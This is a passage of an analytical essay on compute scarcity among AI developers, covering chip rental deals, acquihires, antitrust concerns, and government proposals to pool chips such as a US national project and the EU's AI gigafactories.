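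Customers have reason to keep more than one supplier. When the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable models in 2026, customers saw that they could lose access to a model at short notice. *The Warring States Period* predicts that this will push more of them towards models they can control themselves. Even a developer with a clearly better model would then struggle to win the whole market.

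Rich companies can also keep paying for another attempt, as Meta did. *The Warring States Period* acknowledges that its author had expected the cost of AI to concentrate the industry around OpenAI, Anthropic and a few incumbents, and had underestimated how willing investors were to fund challengers. The essay counts ten large developers worldwide: five American, four Chinese and Mistral in France.

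tmychow made a similar forecast in 2025. A training run in 2028 would cost about $19 billion and need a data centre costing $152–304 billion, so the big technology companies could support only a handful of labs between them. The spending came sooner than that. Alphabet's capital spending will be about $200 billion in 2026 alone, though much of it serves cloud customers and other products. Yet all five leading American developers are still training new models. Either the financial limit is further away than tmychow thought, or investors haven't yet stopped paying for developers that will eventually fail.

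### What developers did when they ran short

None of the leading developers has merged with another. They have sold themselves to companies in other businesses, hired each other's staff and rented each other's chips. The table lists the main cases.

| Company | What it did | What it was short of | Was chip scarcity the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, 2024 | Made licensing and hiring deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Money for larger training runs | Partly, because it made compute expensive |
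| Meta, 2025 | Hired researchers and bought into other AI companies | Talent | No |
| xAI, February 2026 | Merged into SpaceX | Probably money | Not directly |
| SpaceX, 2026 | Bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool | Coding data and customers | No |
| SpaceXAI, May 2026 | Rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic | Demand for its own models | No |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Rented Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI | Chips | Yes |
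| Reflection AI, June 2026 | Rented chips from SpaceX | Chips and money | Partly |

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason was that these companies realised how few developers the market could support as costs rose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the same pattern more generally, with start-ups giving larger companies access to their innovations in return for computing infrastructure and the latest models. Chips were scarce at the time, but a start-up with much more money could probably have got some.

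xAI's merger had little to do with a lack of chips. It already had its own large data centres, but it was spending heavily on them and had less AI revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, notes that income from its later rental deals went straight to SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public. (A REIT is a company that owns property and lives off the rent.) A parent with a rocket and satellite business could raise money on terms that xAI alone might not have got.

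SpaceX used data from Cursor to train Grok 4.5, which made SpaceX competitive again after weaker models. Cursor may have wanted access to SpaceX's chips, so scarcity could have contributed to its decision to sell. The purchase met SpaceX's need for data, which more chips would not have done.

### Two sides of the Colossus deal

Anthropic was clearly short of chips when it rented Colossus 1. Its tighter usage limits at peak hours moved some work to quieter times, but Alderson points out that this could help only for a while because demand was growing so fast.

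SpaceX, by contrast, had chips it was not using. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that network delays and mismatched chips made it hard for the company to connect the site to its other data centres. SpaceX's filing describes the deal as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, because chips that were awkward to use for training Grok could still serve Claude's users, and Grok had too few users to keep them busy.

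The contract gives Anthropic less security than its length suggests, because SpaceX can end it too. Musk wrote that SpaceX requested the short term. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. As of June, either side could give 90 days' notice starting in about August 2026. By October there were two agreements, and the earliest notice date was in January 2027 for one and March for the other. SpaceX could therefore take back some of the chips as early as April 2027 if it needed them to build a better Grok.

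Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs at short notice, or about $11.50 per GPU per hour. If these are GB200s, that is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, three times what OpenAI pays on average.

At that price, every 100,000 H100e that SpaceX keeps for its own models costs it about $4 billion a year in lost rent. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half of its money from these rentals. Musk has warned that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI, and has given less priority to some internal projects, such as the image generator Grok Imagine. Scarcity could thus push a developer out of the frontier without a merger or bankruptcy, because it can earn more by renting out its chips.

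SpaceX has not made that choice. It planned to have more than a million GPUs running by the end of 2026, enough to supply tenants and still train large models.

### Renting instead of merging

A rental gives a developer the chips without the staff, debts and products it would get in a merger. The owner keeps its own lab and can choose not to renew the contract. The two sides also don't have to agree on what either company is worth, which would be difficult when valuations change by hundreds of billions of dollars within months. Rentals are also less likely to need antitrust approval.

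Other industries share expensive equipment in the same way. tmychow gives the example of high-speed trading firms, which send prices between Chicago and New Jersey through chains of microwave towers. There are only a few good places for the towers, so the firms have settled on three main networks without merging. At least five competitors use the largest network.

Smaller developers can rent chips too, but this doesn't bring them to the frontier. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American start-up, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month until the end of 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. That is enough to rent about 45,000 to 137,000 H100e, depending on whether Reflection pays Google's price or OpenAI's. A competitive developer probably needs at least 700,000 at the end of 2026.

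Mergers between small developers wouldn't help much either. Two developers with 500,000 H100e each would together have 14% of OpenAI's likely compute, and they would need a third partner to reach 20%. The three companies would then have to agree on one leader, one research plan and one set of products. Selling to a hyperscaler is simpler. Investors in new labs often plan for this with contracts that repay them first if the lab fails and an incumbent buys it.

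Mergers become more attractive if chip rents stay high for years or if chip owners stop renting to competitors. A developer that loses its chips and can't find others may then have to sell itself to a company that has them.

### What antitrust authorities have said

Antitrust authorities have focused mostly on partnerships between developers and their chip and cloud suppliers. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. That year, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned that companies that control important inputs might restrict access to them, and that partnerships could extend the power of the largest companies. In July, the American, British and EU authorities raised similar concerns in a joint statement.

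The hiring deals of 2024 worried competition authorities because they may have been disguised takeovers. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, recommends that authorities examine such deals even when they fall below the usual thresholds for merger review.

Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that after several years of investigations, there is still little evidence of lasting market power or harm to competition. The changes of leader in 2026 support this view for AI models, but they are weak evidence about chips, where Nvidia and TSMC have kept very large market shares for years.

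American authorities may also give competitors more room to cooperate. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations between companies. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, replied that collaboration can increase competition in industries with high fixed costs, especially AI. Guidance that reflects this view could make it easier for two developers to share a data centre.

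A full merger between leading developers would face much more resistance. Regulators commonly measure market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Based on their shares of compute at the end of 2025, the five leading American developers score about 2,200. A merger of Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, the two smallest, would add over 300. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, regulators presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800. They would probably measure sales instead of compute. They might also include Chinese developers, which would lower the score, and they might approve the purchase of a developer that would otherwise fail.

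### From 26 chipmakers to three

Chipmaking shows how much rising costs can reduce the number of companies in an industry. In the early 2000s, 26 companies made chips of the 130-nanometre generation, according to tmychow. In 2020, only three made 7-nanometre chips. A leading factory cost about $31 million in today's money in the late 1960s and costs $20 billion or more now. The OECD says such a factory pays off only for companies that operate at very large scale. The number of memory-chip makers fell in a similar way.

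If today's ten large AI developers disappeared at the same rate, about three would remain in 2036. That estimate could be too high, because leading developers' compute bills have been tripling or quadrupling every year, while the cost of a chip factory used to double every four years. But AI revenue has also grown extremely fast, and the number of survivors depends on both costs and revenue.

Chipmakers that stopped trying to make the most advanced chips often stayed in business. GlobalFoundries and UMC, for example, still make older kinds of chips in large numbers. AI developers that fall behind could likewise stay in business by selling cheaper models, but they would face more competition than those chipmakers because anyone can run open-weight models.

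A lead in chipmaking is also harder to overturn than a lead in AI development. Intel held 80–90% of the market for PC processors at its peak, and tmychow thinks AMD could break its hold only after Intel had stagnated for a decade. TSMC's customers need about five years to move to another manufacturer, whereas many of Anthropic's could move to OpenAI within weeks. A chipmaker that fell behind could not rent TSMC's factories to catch up, while Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI can all rent chips from the same competitor.

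## Could governments pool chips to keep a developer at the frontier?

Governments could pool chips in three ways. They could combine private companies' compute in a national project, share the cost of a developer with other states through a multinational laboratory, or buy compute for researchers and smaller companies to share. Several governments already do the last of these on a small scale.

A government paying the same price as OpenAI would have to spend $9–30 billion a year to rent the 0.7 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e) that a competitive developer probably needs at the end of 2026. It would also have to hire researchers.

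### An American Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast in part IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", that the US government would be seriously considering such a project by around 2026 or 2027.

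Supporters worry about spying as well as Chinese competition. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that the technology is too important to leave so exposed.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run a national project could carry out if it had ample money and combined most of America's AI compute. At its peak, the Apollo programme took about 0.8% of American economic output, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales gave a similar result, 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would be possible by then.

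Private spending has since grown far beyond the Apollo budget. Analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend $777 billion in 2026, so an extra $244 billion would make less difference than it seemed likely to in 2025. Most of the gain would have to come from combining chips that companies already have.

The five leading American developers will probably have about 20 million H100e together at the end of 2026, almost three times as much as OpenAI alone. If OpenAI's compute quadruples every year, combining all five fleets would give the project as much compute as OpenAI would have on its own about nine months later. Berg and Ho thought consolidation alone would save about a year. But roughly half of these chips serve customers, and the project could use them for research only by cutting those customers off.

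Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, which looks too low. Nvidia's GB200s would need about 22 gigawatts for the same computing speed. Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed needs only 40% of its full power. Newer chips will be more efficient, and a project that took over existing data centres would also get their power supply. But a single site for all the chips would be much harder to build than they suggest.

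The US government has some of the legal powers it would need. The Defense Production Act lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers', and it used the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Berg and Ho suggest using it to get power equipment sooner and to requisition electricity from nearby plants. The act would be less useful for chips, because most of the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, outside American jurisdiction. Taking over the companies' existing chips would probably require new legislation, or at least lead to long court cases.

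By December 2026 the government had not combined the companies' chips in any such project.

### A laboratory shared by several states

Proposals for a multinational laboratory often use the name "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states jointly fund. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) uses Airbus as the example instead, which European governments created in the 1970s by pooling money and talent to compete with Boeing. The proposed laboratory would train open-weight models and give them away as a kind of public utility.

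*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) makes the most detailed case that middle-sized powers have the necessary resources. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The paper also argues that these powers could pool enough compute to produce a frontier model within a few years, but would probably need to invest much more to keep up afterwards.

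The proposals disagree about who should belong. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, favours a coalition of liberal democracies. Europe would contribute money and industry, Canada and Britain would contribute researchers, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their positions in the chip supply chain. Australia, Canada and Norway could host data centres. He considers infighting a large risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied states. This would give the developer much better access to chips but leave it dependent on the US government.

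European countries have agreed to set up a small version. The European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture, is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027 with just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. If it spent €1 billion only on compute, it could rent about 87,000 H100e for one year, an eighth of the lowest estimate of what a competitive developer needs. The European Commission also opened a competition in February 2026 to fund one project that would train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU (2026)).

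Europe could afford a much larger laboratory. In the middle scenario for chip supply, a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute would pay about $120 billion a year for it in 2031. That is roughly 0.6% of the EU's current economic output, a smaller share than the United States spent on Apollo. But no group of governments has proposed a budget close to that size.

### Seven gigafactories

The EU's main plan is to support up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that companies will build and run. The minimum sizes in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) are already in H100e:

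| Type of site | Number of sites | First phase, each | Second phase, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Large | 3 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| All seven together | 7 | 220,000 | 600,000 |

The 600,000 H100e could complete about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 30% of peak speed. That is nearly twice the compute of a $1.5 billion frontier run in 2026, but only a twentieth of the run that Matsuoka expects in 2030. The sites could therefore train a model that would have been competitive in 2026, if all seven ran only that job together.

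The EU-funded sites will have other customers. EU money can cover at most 17% of the cost of each site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. In return, public bodies get a share of the computing time, which they will divide among researchers, start-ups and government users. If that share is about a third, it comes to 200,000 H100e at full size. For very large jobs, such as training a big model, an operator need only offer a single block of compute "on a best-efforts basis".

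The EU and its member states plan to contribute up to €10 billion to AI gigafactories ($11.4 billion, according to Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026)). Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion share is firm, and the rest depends on the next EU budget, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Companies are supposed to invest another €20 billion or more. The project is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies, but part of it could serve those companies, because hyperscalers may be among the main customers.

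Some sites may be larger than the minimum. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, describes a French bid that aims for the equivalent of 288,000 H100s. Seven sites of that size would have about 2 million H100e, enough for one competitive developer at the end of 2026. That would not be enough at the end of 2028, when the leader may have about 30 million and a rival would need at least 3 million.

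### Thirty million dollars for American researchers

The United States has a much smaller public programme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. CNAS reports that Congress approved $30 million to continue it through the 2026 fiscal year, when hyperscalers were expected to invest about $690 billion, 23,000 times as much. At OpenAI's price, $30 million would rent about 2,300 H100e for a year.

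This programme lets universities study models and test ideas while high chip prices are pushing them out of the market, which is why CNAS wants Congress to expand it. It was never meant to create a frontier developer. The next table compares the public and multinational plans with the 7 million H100e that OpenAI is likely to have at the end of 2026. For the American programme and the European lab, it shows the compute they could rent for one year if they spent all the money listed on it.

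| Project | Compute (H100e) | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource, $30 million | 2,300 | 0.03% |
| JUPITER, Europe's most powerful public AI computer | 24,000 | 0.3% |
| European Future AI Lab, €1 billion | 87,000 | 1.2% |
| Gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 | 3% |
| Gigafactories, second phase | 600,000 | 9% |
| Seven sites as large as the French bid | 2.0 million | 29% |

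Only the last row is clearly within the range for a competitive developer (a tenth to a third), and those chips would arrive years after the comparison date.

### Why money isn't enough

A government with $20 billion to spend might still not get the chips soon, because long-term contracts tie up much of the production capacity for wafers and memory, according to CNAS. A late buyer has to order companies to change their deliveries, offer suppliers something they need, or outbid someone who can resell chips or computing time.

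The certainty of an order also matters to chip suppliers. In March 2026, while regulators were holding up sales of H200 chips to China, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity reserved for those chips to its newer Rubin chips, for which American companies had already placed firm orders. A coalition of governments that needs a year to approve its budget would struggle to compete with such customers.

The United Arab Emirates had plenty of money but still had to negotiate with the US government, which considered letting it import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year. The talks covered where the chips would be, who would run them and what the country would provide in return. CEPA, a Washington think tank, compares such deals to agreements on military bases or nuclear cooperation. If all the chips were GB200s, 500,000 of them would provide almost 1.3 million H100e, about twice the gigafactories'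 minimum at full size.

The EU has tried a friendlier approach: the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help its AI gigafactories get chips, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). A letter of intent is a much weaker commitment than a paid order. Nearly all the AI chips in European data centres come from a few suppliers outside the EU (Ceccarelli (2026), in *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*).

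### What four chip-making countries could ask for

South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan each have something chip makers need. A competitive developer would need about 550,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips to reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Those chips contain roughly 100 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or 5% of a yearly supply of 2 billion gigabytes. Packaging them would take about 38,000 wafers, or 3% of what TSMC could package in 2026.

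South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung, is therefore in a strong position. Its government could ask Nvidia to reserve a few per cent of its chips for a Korean or allied laboratory in return for a reliable supply of memory. But SK Hynix has long-term agreements, and breaking them would damage its reputation with customers who are looking for other suppliers.

Taiwan could ask for even more, because of TSMC. But it relies on American military support, so diverting capacity from American companies against Washington's wishes would be a serious risk.

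The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Blocking deliveries would eventually reduce the chip supply for everyone without providing any chips to a European laboratory. The Dutch government could more usefully help arrange a trade in which a chip maker receives machines earlier in return for reserving some of its output for Europe. Earlier delivery is valuable because the machines are in such short supply. The US government also has a say because ASML uses American parts.

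Japan's influence is spread among many companies that supply chemicals, silicon wafers and factory equipment. Its government can also attach conditions to its subsidies for chip factories. But even dies from TSMC's planned 3-nanometre factory in Japan would need memory and packaging from elsewhere.

A coalition of these countries could bargain for finished chips much more effectively than any one of them alone. So far, most have instead joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chain from minerals to AI models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined only in June 2026 after initial opposition from France. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes this as a sign of European disunity, and adds that countries tend to follow Washington's plan because they haven't made one of their own.

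### Would pooling make AI safer?

The safety argument depends on whether the pooled project replaces existing developers or adds to them. An American project that absorbed all five leading developers would end the competition between them, so it could delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a domestic rival. A new European laboratory would add a developer and make agreements harder to reach. Its supporters could argue that it would have a public mandate and might share its safety research, but it would also be under pressure to prove it could keep up.

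A national project might also leave less time for safety work, because it could bring very large training runs forward by about two years, as Berg and Ho estimated. Better protection against spies would help keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, but putting all the research in one organisation would give spies a single target.

Pooling could also start a race between blocs. If the United States combined its companies' chips, China would have a strong reason to do the same. Two government projects would probably be harder to slow down than companies that both governments could regulate, even if the race has already begun, as supporters of a national project argue.

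The strongest objection to a single national project is that it would give one government control of the most capable AI, with no domestic competitor and perhaps little public scrutiny. A multinational laboratory could divide control among its members, but if every member had a veto, it would make decisions slowly. Private ownership also concentrates power, so the fair comparison is between a national project and three or four very large companies, which at least have to compete and obey a government they don't run.

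### Independence, cost and delay

For countries without a frontier developer, independence is probably the best argument for pooling chips. A foreign government can cut off access to a model overnight, whereas installed chips keep working even if new deliveries stop. But a country can get much of this independence without training a frontier model. Grogan points out that a government doesn't depend on the supplier's policies or finances if it holds the model's parameters. Running an open-weight model on public chips would leave the country perhaps five to eight months behind the frontier, at a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

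Sharing also saves money by avoiding duplicated research, but member states tend to want some of the jobs and data centres in return for funding. The gigafactory plan would support sites in at least seven countries, so it loses some of the benefit of having the chips in one place.

The EU's timetable also shows how slow joint procurement can be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The EU announces the investment plan |
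| June 2025 | Companies and governments submit 77 early proposals |
| January 2026 | The EU changes its rules to allow the gigafactories |
| July 2026 | Formal bidding opens |
| 3 December 2026 | Deadline for the larger sites, moved from 12 November |
| 4 February 2027 | Deadline for the medium-sized sites |
| Second half of 2028 | The first sites could open, if builders use the full 18 months allowed |

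The Commission first extended the deadline in October after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The absence of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because bidders often wait until the last few days. The second extension applied only to the medium-sized sites and gave governments more time to approve their own contributions (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

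Between the announcement and the end of 2028, the leading developer's compute is likely to grow over 70-fold. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months. Governments can act faster in an emergency, as they did during the pandemic, but they would first have to agree that the situation was an emergency.

A public laboratory may also have less incentive to keep up than a company that loses customers whenever its model falls behind. Airbus is a good counterexample, since it began with government support and became a lasting competitor to Boeing. But an aircraft model can sell for decades, while AI developers replace their best models within months. A public laboratory would need a budget that grew quickly and managers who could change course without every member state's approval.

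### Controlling access without pooling

Governments have so far pooled chips only in relatively small public computers such as JUPITER. Otherwise, they have controlled access to chips and models. The United States decides which countries can buy advanced chips, and in 2026 it began intervening directly in the release of frontier models.

In February the American government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, using two laws meant to protect official purchases. Grogan reports that Anthropic challenged the decision in court in March. The decision did not stop other customers from using Anthropic's models.

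The government went further in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

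None of these actions moved chips from one developer to another. Anthropic kept its compute while its best models were unavailable, and could still use it for research or older models. A ban lasting many months would be different, because Anthropic depends on revenue to pay for its chips. Such a ban could push a developer off the frontier without the government taking any of its chips, and cloud companies could then rent the unused capacity to its competitors.
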